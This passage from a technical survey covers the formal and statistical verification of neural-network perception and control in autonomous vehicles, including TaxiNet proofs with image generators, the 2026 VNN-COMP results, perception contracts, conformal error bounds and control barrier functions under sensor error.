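For a small controller, the input set is easy to write down. ACAS Xu, one of the oldest benchmarks, consists of networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, so a property can give a range for each input. The first attempts to verify these networks took from seconds to days per property, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

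A network that processes camera images has far more inputs, and the property to be proved is also hard to define. Proving that a network recognises every runway would require defining every combination of pixel values that looks like a runway. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead", which depends on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road. There is no established way to define such a set of images mathematically, as ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) also point out in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*. Researchers have tried three substitutes for a definition.

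One is a geometric camera model, which computes the pixels from the position of the camera and the shape of the scene. It needs an exact description of the scene, so it suits simple or carefully scanned surroundings. The MetaRoom benchmark in the 2026 competition uses dense 3D scans of indoor scenes to calculate how each pixel can change when the camera moves slightly. In 93 of 100 problems, the best tools proved that the network's classification stays the same. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 20 m/s covers in half a microsecond.

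Another substitute leaves out the images. Engineers run the network on labelled test images, count how often it reports each wrong value in each true state, and put these frequencies into a probabilistic model of the vehicle. A program can then compute, say, the probability that an aircraft leaves the runway within a minute. This works for networks of any size, because the model does not contain the network. However, simple models of this kind draw the error at each step independently, so they would greatly underestimate the risk from the overturned truck, where one miss makes the next one likely. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, favour versions that vary with environmental conditions. These would help only if someone had foreseen the condition and collected data on it.

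The third substitute is a second neural network that generates the images. The most detailed proofs so far use this approach, mainly for an aircraft taxiing down a runway.

### TaxiNet and its image generator

TaxiNet is a neural network that uses images from a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate the aircraft's distance p from the runway's centreline and its heading error θ, the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's. The steering angle is then φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, with p in metres and both angles in degrees. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) set out to prove that this system keeps a Cessna 208B on the runway at 5 m/s. Their images came from a flight simulator, and TaxiNet received them in greyscale at 8 × 16 pixels.

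The generator was trained on 10,000 images from a 200 m stretch of one runway. Its inputs are p, θ and two variables that represent other differences between images, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Feeding the generator's output into TaxiNet creates a single network with four inputs instead of 128. It is easy to state a range for each input, so ordinary verification tools apply.

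For the closed-loop analysis, Katz and colleagues divided the possible values of p and θ into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool computed the smallest and largest steering angles that TaxiNet could cause with any image the generator can produce there. They then used the equations of motion to calculate the range of positions and headings one time step later, and counted every cell that overlapped this range as reachable. Repeating this step shows where the aircraft could go from any starting cell.

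This showed that an aircraft that starts anywhere on the 20 m wide runway with a reasonably small heading error never leaves the runway. It also showed that an aircraft that starts on the runway with a heading error below 10° reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there, which makes that region an invariant set.

The second result doesn't mean that the aircraft stays on the runway in the meantime. Even with perfect perception, an aircraft that starts at the edge, pointing 10° outwards, would go about 40 cm over the edge before the steering rule turned it back. The first analysis therefore gives no guarantee when the aircraft is near the edge and pointing away from the centre.

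Katz and colleagues call such states inconclusive rather than unsafe. The analysis overestimates the set of reachable states at every step, so it can count a cell as reachable even though no real trajectory leads there. It can therefore prove safety but can't produce a counterexample.

#### What the generator leaves out

The proofs cover exactly the images that the generator can produce, so Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one. One candidate generator produced only views between the dashes of the centreline, and a proof based on it would have ignored every image with a dash. They rejected it and used another whose images matched the training images much better. But a comparison with training images can't show how well a generator covers conditions that the training data lacks. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day for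 future work, and the proof wouldn't cover a vehicle parked on the runway either.

An attacker can also produce images outside the generator's set without changing the scene. In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) simulated an attack on the same taxiing task, with the same image size and steering rule. Changing each pixel by up to about 2% of the brightness range made the aircraft leave the runway. (GUARDIAN itself is a safety filter that computes bounds on the network's output during operation, which took about 0.03 seconds per step.) This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, because the generator would not normally produce the altered images, but it shows that the proof can stop applying after very small changes.

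#### Tighter closed-loop analysis

Cai and colleagues found two sources of unnecessary pessimism in the method of Katz and colleagues. The first arises within a single step. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline and a cell contains headings from 2° to 2.5°. With perfect perception, the rule steers back by 0.88° at 2° and by 1.1° at 2.5°. The method records only the range of corrections, so it combines the 2.5° heading with the 0.88° correction, which never happens. The toy network analysis lost information in the same way, when intervals allowed h₁ and h₂ to reach 2 together. The second source is the rounding to whole cells after every step.

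The new method makes the equations of motion part of the network and chains several control steps into one larger network, so the verification tool can track dependencies across those steps. On the taxiing task, the older method's final reachable set was 175% larger, and the new method verified cases where the older one had failed.

Cai and colleagues also analysed an emergency braking system whose networks include convolutional and transformer layers, the building blocks of modern vision systems. The generated images had 24 times as many values as in the taxiing task. The older method could not prove any state safe, but the new one made the analysis possible. Chaining steps makes the analysis more demanding, since each additional step adds another copy of the generator, the controller and the equations of motion.

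### What the tools can handle in 2026

The 2026 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compared 13 tools on 30 sets of problems. A year earlier, eight teams had worked on 25 sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In the main track of 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

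The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN on the problems closest to vehicle perception, along with two general image classifiers.

| Problem set | Input | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet with image generator | 4 numbers | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Distance to a car in a generated image | 5 numbers | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera (MetaRoom) | 32 × 56 colour image | 93 | 6 | 1 |
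| Simplified YOLO object detector | 52 × 52 colour image | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 colour image | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 224 × 224 colour image | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 32 × 32 colour image | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The TaxiNet problems come from another way of analysing the closed loop, in which ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replaced the combined generator and controller with simple linear formulas, each with a stated error margin for one region of the state space. The competition problems test whether the network stays within these margins. Nine tools settled all 60, with an average limit of 15 minutes per problem. In the one counterexample, the network's output fell outside the margin, so that formula would need a wider margin or a smaller region to be reliable.

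In the second row, the tools check whether a network's estimate of the distance to a car matches the distance the generator was meant to depict. The 12 counterexamples are hard to interpret because either the estimate or the generated image could be wrong.

The traffic sign results are the most worrying. These networks mostly use the values +1 and −1 to save computing power, and the best one correctly classifies 96% of German test signs. But α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of 45 problems, and no tool proved robustness in any of the 45. High accuracy on test images evidently doesn't imply robustness to small changes in them.

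The tools can handle some large networks, such as VGG16, which has 138 million parameters. But the difficulty depends heavily on how much of the image may change and by how much. The YOLO detector in the table is a much smaller version of a real one, and its images have 2,704 pixels, whereas a car's camera typically delivers millions. On a network from Collins Aerospace with 1.2 million inputs, four tools settled all six problems, but every answer was a counterexample, which is usually much easier to find than a proof that none exists.

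Closed-loop verification lags behind. Cai and colleagues report that the networks in the 2023 round of ARCH-COMP, a competition for closed-loop tools, generally had only a few dozen neurons and up to six layers. VNN-COMP now also includes some closed-loop properties, such as the stability of a simulated drone with six inputs. Two tools settled all 80 of those problems, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to the other 12. The drone problems don't involve camera images.

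#### NNV3 and larger models

NNV, a verification toolbox from Vanderbilt University, covers an unusually wide range of networks. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents version 3, whose additions include support for short videos. Version 3 proved robustness for 7 of 10 four-frame clips of handwritten digits, taking an average of 35 to 38 seconds per clip. For TinyYOLO, an object detector, it used bounds estimated from samples, which hold with high probability but are not proofs. It does not yet support attention layers, which transformers depend on.

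Another new feature of NNV3 accounts for changes to the network itself. Engineers often round a network's parameters so that it runs faster on a vehicle's computer, but the rounded network is not exactly the one they verified. For rounding errors of the size that 8-bit numbers cause in one layer of a small digit classifier, NNV3 proved that the classification was safe for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method.

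Zheng and colleagues consider large foundation models, such as vision-language models, very hard to verify directly because of their scale and the difficulty of specifying correct behaviour. They recommend concentrating proofs on the interfaces around these models, where engineers can state what correct behaviour is.

#### How far to trust a "proved"

The tools can have bugs. The competition's 2026 results list 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they count a claimed proof as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may well be right, but the competition had no independent way to confirm its proofs.

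Rounding adds a smaller doubt, since many verification methods assume exact arithmetic but a vehicle's computer rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues want verification tools eventually to output proofs that a separate program can check, as theorem provers do. Until then, an assurance case that relies on a tool's result should list the tool's correctness as an assumption.

### Small pixel changes and other attacks

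Most verification research starts from a recorded image, rather than a generator or camera model, and lets every pixel change by at most some small amount ε. With ε = 1/255, each pixel can change by at most one brightness level out of 256. The resulting set of images is easy to define and covers slight sensor noise. Katz and colleagues note that it doesn't cover skid marks or different lighting. With ε this small, it also doesn't include any image of an overturned truck if the recorded image shows the truck upright.

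It is also an odd model of an attacker. Someone who can change individual pixels has access to the camera's data and little reason to limit each change to one brightness level, unless they need to hide it from a person or a detector. Without that access, an attacker has to change the scene, for example by putting a sticker on a sign, which changes a few pixels by a lot.

Raising ε until it covers the sticker doesn't work, because the set would then include almost every possible image. Even moderate increases reduce both accuracy and provable robustness. In the 2026 competition, one type of network trained to be verifiable classified 84% of small test images correctly when its designers aimed for ε = 2/255, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66%. For ε = 8/255, the figures fell to 57% and 35%.

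A better set for a patch would let the pixels under it take any value and keep all others fixed. Existing tools can express this, and the VGG16 problems include some in which only selected pixels change. But a 10 × 10 patch fits into a 52 × 52 image in 1,849 positions, so covering every position in one recorded image takes 1,849 proofs. A real patch also looks larger and changes angle as the car approaches. Bounds tend to be loose when pixels can range from black to white, so many of these proofs would probably fail even if the network were robust.

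Spoofed laser returns fit the model even less well. They can move a measured point by several metres or add points where there is no object, so the false scan is far from the true one. In principle, someone could define the set of all scans with up to a given number of false points, but none of the problem sets that Ladner and colleagues describe does this.

A genuine stop sign in the wrong place makes the car stop where it shouldn't, even though the image is accurate and the network reads the sign correctly. As with the false lane images that Khazraei and colleagues analysed, no proof about the network can rule out this kind of harm. The car would need a map or another sensor to detect the problem.

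## Statistical bounds on perception error

Engineers can record a few thousand images of broken-down trucks, measure the network's error on each, and estimate its error on new ones, without defining the set of all such images. The result is weaker than a proof for every input in a set, because it holds only with some probability and only for cases that resemble the recorded ones. However, the method works for networks of any size, and the images can come from real cameras instead of a generator.

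### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a bound on perception error that the network meets and that is tight enough for the vehicle to drive safely. A bound of 500 m on the error in the estimated gap is almost certainly true, but a car that allowed for it would never move. A bound of 10 cm would make control easy, but the errors of real networks would often exceed it.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a map M that assigns a set of estimates M(x) to each true state x. It must meet two conditions:

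- **Conformance:** for every state in a stated region and every environment in a stated set, the estimate that perception produces lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** the vehicle meets its safety requirement whichever estimates from M(x) the controller receives.

If both conditions hold and the vehicle never leaves the stated region, it is safe with its real perception software. For the stopping car, M(x) could contain every estimate that overstates the gap by at most 3 m. Correctness then follows from the invariance proof for a car that brakes when its reported margin drops to 3 m. Conformance is a claim about how the network performs under particular conditions, such as dry roads in daylight, and has to be supported with data.

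#### Searching for safe conditions

The same paper's DaRePC algorithm searches for environments in which such a contract exists. It samples states and environmental conditions, runs the perception software on them, and fits a centre and a radius for M(x) so that a chosen share of the estimates falls inside. It then computes the states the vehicle could reach if perception returned any estimate in M(x). If all of them meet the requirement, the search ends. If at some moment all of them violate it, the algorithm reports a counterexample. If only some violate it, the algorithm splits the starting states into smaller sets, drops environmental conditions with large perception errors, and fits a new contract.

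The number of samples comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If a share p̂ of n samples conforms to the contract, the true share is at least p̂ − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability 1 − δ. Inferring a true share of at least 90% from a measured 91%, with δ = 0.1%, takes about 34,500 samples. The inequality applies only to a contract fixed before sampling, but DaRePC fits the contract to the same samples, so the true share could be slightly lower than the bound.

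#### Landing by camera

In the first case study, a simulated aircraft starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point and descends at 3°. A neural network finds key points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into a position and orientation. The aircraft has to stay inside a series of successively smaller boxes. Li and colleagues varied the ambient brightness and the angle of the sun.

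After 12 rounds of refinement, DaRePC found a set of lighting conditions with a contract that 92.4% of the samples met. It removed most conditions with very dim or very bright ambient light. It also removed a region where the ambient light was nearly ideal but the sun stood at roughly 14° to 23°, because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the key points. In dimmer ambient light, the same sun angles helped by making up for the missing light, an interaction that a tester varying one factor at a time could easily have missed.

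All 30 simulated landings under the accepted conditions were safe, while 8 of 10 under the rejected conditions failed. For another set of starting positions, the algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulations from it failed.

The proof requires every estimate to conform, so it covers less than these results suggest. In the 30 safe landings, 98.6% of estimates conformed, leaving about 14 per landing that did not. The aircraft landed safely despite them, but the theorem doesn't account for this. Even if one landing in ten failed, there would also be about a 4% chance of 30 successes in a row.

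#### Flying through gates

The second case is a drone that flies through a series of gates in a photorealistic simulator. Its perception was so sensitive to fog and darkness that Li and colleagues aimed for only 70% conformance. After 23 refinements they reached 72.4%, for conditions close to clear air and bright light. All 20 test flights under those conditions succeeded, and 19 of 20 under other conditions failed. More than a quarter of the samples fell outside the contract, so the evidence for safety comes mainly from the test flights. DaRePC seems more valuable here for finding dangerous conditions than for proving the remaining ones safe.

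### Using a contract while the vehicle is moving

A perception contract maps the true state to possible estimates, but a moving vehicle has only the estimate. An inverse perception contract instead maps an estimate to a set of states that should contain the true one.

In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) estimated bounds on the perception error of a real quadcopter that had to find a landing pad with its camera. They trained a small neural network on 5,000 measurements to draw an ellipsoid around the pad's likely position. If the ellipsoid fitted into a box of 10 × 10 × 5 cm, the drone landed. Otherwise it flew closer and measured again. It landed safely in all 10 runs, whereas a version that relied on its first estimate failed in 9 of 10.

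The ellipsoid missed the true position in only 0.19% of test measurements. But when Sun and colleagues enlarged the camera's image buffer, so that images arrived later than in the training data, the miss rate rose to 11.05%, even though the pad, the room and the camera were the same.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* applies the idea to cruise control. If the camera reports a gap of 50 m and the inverse contract gives a range of 44 to 52 m, the controller receives 44 m, the riskiest value in the range. The controller stays the same. If the range always contains the true state, a theorem guarantees that the car stays in its safe set.

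The simulated tests combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 scenarios were safe. With real perception networks, all 45 scenarios in rain and fog ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of them safe, and those 33 took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. In the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the range. On test data, the range contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

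Nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering controller, and another controller had none. So the harm caused when perception error exceeds its bound depends partly on the controller, and can't be predicted from a conformance figure alone.

### Conformal prediction

The methods so far fit a model of the error and then check how often it holds. Conformal prediction directly produces an error bound that holds with a chosen probability, and it needs no assumptions about the network or the shape of the error distribution.

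Suppose engineers have recorded 999 errors on images that they didn't use for training. If a new image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any rank among all 1,000 errors, so the probability that it is among the 990 smallest is 99%. The 990th smallest recorded error, say 2.6 m, is therefore a 99% bound for the new one. In general, with K recorded errors and an allowed failure probability δ, the bound is the recorded error with rank ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, as Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*.

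This rank must not exceed K, so K must be at least (1 − δ)/δ. A 99% bound therefore needs at least 99 recorded errors, and with exactly 99 the bound is the largest of them. A failure probability of one in a million needs at least 999,999. Conformal prediction thus needs little data for moderate probabilities, but for very small ones it is no more data-efficient than simple counting.

The 99% is also an average over all the sets of errors the engineers might have recorded. Lindemann and colleagues give the distribution for one particular set. With 999 errors, the real failure rate is between about 0.5% and 1.6% nine times out of ten. With only 99, there is a 5% chance that it exceeds 3%. This difference matters to a developer who will use one bound for years. Choosing a higher rank gives a larger but safer bound.

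#### From one image to a whole trip

A car that takes ten images a second while approaching a truck for ten seconds relies on 100 estimates, and one bad estimate at the wrong moment may be enough to cause a crash. If the error bound on each estimate has a 1% chance of failing, the guarantee that all 100 bounds hold could be worthless.

The simplest remedy is to add up the risks of the individual steps. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) includes a proof that the probability of any failure along a path is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step, even if the failures are related. To keep the total at 1%, each of the 100 steps may contribute 0.01%, which requires at least 9,999 recorded errors for each step. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022), an early application to robots and cars, mentions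 that adding up the risks may make the bounds too cautious.

A better method treats each trip as one case and scores it by its worst error. The worst errors from 99 trips then give a 99% bound that holds for all 100 images of a new trip. This method also counts 100 images of the same overturned truck as one case with one large score, instead of as 100 independent cases.

The drawback is that the largest error may occur when it is harmless. If the network is often 15 m off when the truck is 200 m away, the car must also allow for 15 m at its braking point, even if the errors there never exceed 2 m.

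#### Bounds that depend on the state

*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) solves this by dividing the possible states into regions. It scores each trip by its worst error in each region and divides the allowed risk among the regions. The stopping car could have one bound for gaps above 100 m and a much smaller one near the braking point. More regions make the bounds fit better, but each region gets a smaller share of the allowed risk and needs more data.

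| What the 99% covers | Score from each trip | Fewest trips needed |
|---|---|---|
| One new image | One error | 99 |
| All 100 images, adding up the risks | One error per step | 9,999 |
| All 100 images, one bound | Worst error of the trip | 99 |
| All 100 images, five regions with equal shares of the risk | Worst error in each region | 499 |

A standard reachability analysis then uses these bounds. If the errors stay within their bounds for a whole trip with 95% probability, the computed sets contain the vehicle's true states with at least that probability. An algorithm chooses the regions to keep these sets small.

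*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) compares state-dependent error bounds with bounds that vary only with time. The first test was a standard problem in which an underpowered car, relying on blurred camera images, has to swing out of a valley. With seven regions, the reachable sets had a total width of 4.360, which was 21% less than the best time-based result of 5.508, but the computation took 256 hours instead of 48. With only two regions, the sets were much larger than the time-based ones.

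The second test was a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses LiDAR to take a corner. The total area shrank only slightly, from 2.469 to 2.456 m², and the guaranteed distance from the wall rose from 19.99 to 20.95 cm. The new bounds held on 97.5% of the test trips, compared with just under 95%, so the comparison slightly understates their advantage. Still, how much the regions help depends on how strongly the errors vary with the state.

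*Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (Suganda and Hu, 2026) applies a similar idea to robots that must keep a leader in camera view. The bounds on perception error depend on the formation. In simulation, the robots held their formation more often and more accurately than with one bound for all situations.

### When new cases differ from the recorded ones

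All these guarantees require the new case to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, which means that every order of the cases is equally likely. This condition holds if all the cases are drawn independently from the same source.

The vehicle's controller can break this condition. Waite and colleagues require all recorded trips to come from the controller they want to verify. If a car starts braking earlier because of a new bound, it approaches the truck at different combinations of speed and distance than in the recorded trips. Engineers then have to record new trips with the new controller or show that the change doesn't matter.

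#### Weather

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured the effects of changes in weather or light on object detection. An object detector gives each object a confidence score, and the car ignores objects that score below a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed objects but increases false alarms. Taylor and colleagues used a variant of conformal prediction that limits an average loss. They defined the loss as the share of objects missed in an image and set the limit at 20%.

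A threshold set on clear days missed between 28% and 36% of objects at night. On a different set of images, one threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for each condition brought misses back under 20%, which restored the statistical guarantee. The detector was still poor at night, however, when it raised between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to brake for each one.

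Other studies suggest that the effect depends on the kind of weather. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), dense fog combined with a low sun disturbed perception most. *Beyond Confidence* (2025) reports that conformal guarantees for one set of camera images held under heavy artificial fog, with coverage of 91.1% compared with 90.0% before the fog was added, but weakened gradually under rain, snow and blur. For LiDAR data, coverage stayed above 84.5%. These tests measured object classification rather than distances on a road, so they provide little evidence about the stopping car.

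#### A new city

There is little direct evidence on new cities. In the closest result from the review by Taylor and colleagues, a detector trained on one collection of road images, nuImages, missed 58.1% of objects in another, BDD45K. Its threshold came from data like the training images. But image collections also differ in their cameras and labels, and the detector would have missed some objects in familiar images too.

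By the rank argument, more driving in the first city doesn't solve the problem, because even a million trips there count as only one example of a city. To get a 99% bound for a randomly chosen new city, developers would have to record data in at least 99 cities and score each by its worst error. Recording 99 trips in the new city before the service starts there is much cheaper, but the resulting bound covers only that city.

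#### An attacker

A conformal bound calibrated on trips without attacks, like any error rate measured that way, gives no guarantee when an attacker chooses the cases the system faces. An attacker who can reliably cause a 10 m error can reliably exceed a 2.6 m bound. Adding trips with attacks to the calibration data helps only while attackers keep using the same methods at the same frequency, and an attacker who knows the bound has reason to change them.

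Conformal bounds can still be part of a defence. The results on recovering the state from partly false data depend on knowing how accurate the intact sensors are. A conformal bound can supply this accuracy for a learned sensor, as long as the attacker can't influence that sensor. If three sensors each have a 99% bound, the probability that all three bounds hold is at least 97%.

### Guarantees that allow for a shift

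Some versions of conformal prediction tolerate a limited difference between old and new cases. This difference is usually measured by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most ε, a bound with a failure probability of δ fails with a probability of at most δ + ε. A developer who wants a 99% guarantee and expects a distance of up to 0.5% can calculate a 99.5% bound, which requires at least 199 trips instead of 99. If the distance might be 1% or more, this method cannot give a 99% guarantee with any amount of data.

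The night results show how quickly the allowance becomes too large. The miss rate rose from at most about 20% to between 28% and 36%, so the distance between day and night was at least 8 to 16 percentage points. Allowing for 16 points would require a daytime limit of 4%. No threshold can achieve that, because even at the lowest threshold the detector misses 11% to 18% of the objects.

Another version gives more weight to recorded cases that resemble the new one. Taylor and colleagues cite an experiment with artificial sudden changes in which this weighting reduced the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6%, just within the 20% limit. But the guarantee still depends on the unknown distance, so developers have to choose the weights by judgement.

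Separate bounds for each condition avoid this unknown distance, but the vehicle has to recognise which condition it is in. Taylor and colleagues couldn't reliably identify fog from camera images alone. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a perception component specify the conditions under which its output is valid, and report "unknown" when they no longer hold. This is sensible for fog or a blocked camera, but it wouldn't help with the overturned truck on a sunny day. The car would correctly recognise clear weather and apply a bound from trips on which every truck was upright.

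## Theorems on steering safely when sensors are wrong or attacked

A bound on perception error only makes a car safer if the controller uses it. Control theorists usually do this with a safety filter, which replaces unsafe commands. The two main tools for designing one are control barrier functions and Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Both originally required the true state. Newer theorems cover filters that have only the set of states consistent with the measurements, given how wrong or compromised the sensors may be.

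### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h gives every state a number that is zero or more on the safe set and negative outside it. For the stopping car, h can be the safety margin (gap minus stopping distance). To qualify as a barrier function, h must allow the controller to find, in every safe state x, a command u with

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition limits how fast the margin h may shrink. The limit gets stricter as h gets smaller, and when h reaches zero, the margin may not shrink at all.

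The simplest choice is α(h) = κh, where κ is a positive constant. The condition is then ḣ + κh ≥ 0, so h·e^(κt) never decreases. Therefore h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−κt), which is never negative if h(0) isn't, so the safe set is invariant. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) states the theorem for general α and requires a controller whose commands don't jump when the state changes slightly.

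The stopping car's margin changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b). With κ = 1 per second, the condition becomes a ≤ b(h/v − 1). At 20 m/s and with b = 5 m/s², the car may accelerate when the gap is 80 m. At 60 m it may not accelerate, at 50 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s² at least, and at 40 m it must brake fully. A smaller κ makes the car brake earlier and more gently.

The filter chooses the permitted command closest to the proposed one. If the proposed acceleration is 2 m/s² at a gap of 60 m, the filter reduces it to zero. For most vehicle models, ḣ depends linearly on the command, so finding the closest permitted command is a standard optimisation problem (a quadratic program) that often takes less than a millisecond to solve.

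Finding h is the hard part. The gap alone wouldn't work, because the rate at which it shrinks depends on the current speed, which the brakes can't change instantly, so the designer has to include the stopping distance in h. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Terminal Constraints* that there is no general method for nonlinear systems. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) builds on a technique that constructs barrier functions automatically, and addresses limited inputs and errors in the state estimate.

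### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the safe set directly, without requiring a guess at a suitable h. It treats driving as a game between the controller and a disturbance, such as wind or a slippery road, that is assumed to be as harmful as possible. A function c(x) measures how far state x is from immediate harm, which for the stopping car is the gap. The value V(x) is the smallest c that occurs from x onwards when the controller acts optimally against the worst-case disturbance. If V(x) is zero or more, the controller can keep the vehicle safe whatever the disturbance.

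The computation starts at the end of some time horizon T, where V_T = c, and works backwards:

V_k(x) = min( c(x), max_u min_d V_{k+1}(f(x, u, d)) ).

The value of a state is the smaller of the current c and the value of the next state. The controller picks the command u that maximizes the next value, given that the disturbance d then minimizes it. Repeating this step until the values stop changing gives V.

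Suppose the disturbance is how slippery the road is, so that full braking slows the car at between 4 and 5 m/s². The car is 45 m from the truck at 20 m/s and brakes fully. At 5 m/s² it stops with 5 m to spare, but at 4 m/s² it is 27 m away after one second, still moving at 16 m/s, and needs another 32 m to stop. V is calculated for the worst disturbance, here the slippery road, so it is −5 m and the state is unsafe. In this example V is the gap minus the stopping distance at 4 m/s², so the computation automatically produces the kind of margin that a barrier function's designer has to devise.

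A filter based on V lets a command pass if V will still be zero or more after the next step, even with the worst disturbance. Otherwise it applies the command that maximises V. With this filter, the stopping car would drive normally until the last safe moment and then brake fully, whereas the barrier filter would slow it gradually.

The computer usually stores V on a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, the stopping car needs 10,000 points, a system with four variables needs 100 million, and a drone model with 12 variables needs 10²⁴. Neural networks can approximate such functions for larger systems, and Lunardi and colleagues mention tests with up to 16 variables, but these approximations have no formal guarantee.

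Even an approximate set that contains only safe states may not be invariant. Suppose an approximation of the stopping car's safe set leaves out all speeds between 9 and 11 m/s. A car at 20 m/s can't stop without passing through those speeds, so it has to leave the set.

### Allowing for perception error

Suppose perception may misjudge the gap by up to 4 m in either direction, but the reported speed is correct. At 20 m/s, the car must start braking fully at a reported gap of 44 m instead of 40 m. If the report is accurate, the car stops 4 m early, and if the report is 4 m too short, it stops 8 m early. A barrier filter can allow for the same error by subtracting 4 m from the reported margin. At a reported gap of 60 m, it then requires 1 m/s² of braking, whereas without the subtraction it would allow coasting.

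Errors in speed can require a larger safety margin. If the true speed may also be 2 m/s above the reported 20 m/s, full braking has to start another 8.4 m earlier, when the reported gap is 52.4 m. In both cases the car acts as if it were in the riskiest plausible state, which here is always the one with the shortest gap and the highest speed.

For other vehicles the riskiest state may be less obvious, and it may depend on the command. The general requirement is a single command u for which ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0 in every plausible state x. Dean and colleagues found this difficult to check, so they replaced it with a condition that uses only the estimate x̂ and a bound ε on its error:

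ḣ(x̂, u) − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

The constants L₁, L₂ and L₃ limit how quickly three parts of the original condition can change with the state: the change in h without any command, the function α(h), and the effect of the command on h. The subtracted term is therefore at least as large as any difference that an error of size ε can make. It grows with the size of the command because uncertainty about the state also makes the command's effect on h uncertain, and more so for larger commands. A function h that satisfies this condition is called a measurement-robust control barrier function. Dean and colleagues proved that meeting the condition keeps the true state in the original safe set, and demonstrated this on a simulated Segway.

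The condition adds extra caution because its constants describe the worst case over the whole safe set. If a car's reported speed may be off by 2 m/s and its true speed may be as high as 30 m/s, the formula requires full braking to start 16 m earlier than with perfect perception, although 8.4 m would be enough at 20 m/s. When ε is large, the condition may require more than any command can achieve. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) notes that a measurement-robust function may then not exist even though an ordinary barrier function does.

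Their alternative, the robust control barrier function, doesn't require the designer to know the error bound in advance. A wrong estimate leads the filter to issue a wrong command, so Nanayakkara and colleagues treat the estimation error as a command error of size at most δ. They add a safety term such as γ₁y + γ₂y² to the barrier condition, where y measures how strongly commands affect h. The original safe set stays invariant if δ is at most γ₁; otherwise, only an enlarged set does. With α(h) = κh, the enlarged set includes states down to h = −(δ − γ₁)²/(4κγ₂).

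For the stopping car, h = −1 m means that the gap to the truck is 1 m shorter than the car's stopping distance, so the car will hit the truck at about 3 m/s. A designer can compensate by starting with a smaller safe set, but must know the size of the error to choose it. If commands can be arbitrarily strong, robust barrier functions exist whenever ordinary ones do, but brakes have limited force. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) describes an adaptive version that adjusts γ₁ and γ₂ during operation to avoid unnecessary caution. When errors are large, it too guarantees only that the system stays within an enlarged set.

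If the noise is random and unbounded, none of these conditions can rule out every failure. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (Lin and Egerstedt, 2026) instead proves a bound on the probability that the system stays safe for a limited time.

### Acting on the worst plausible state

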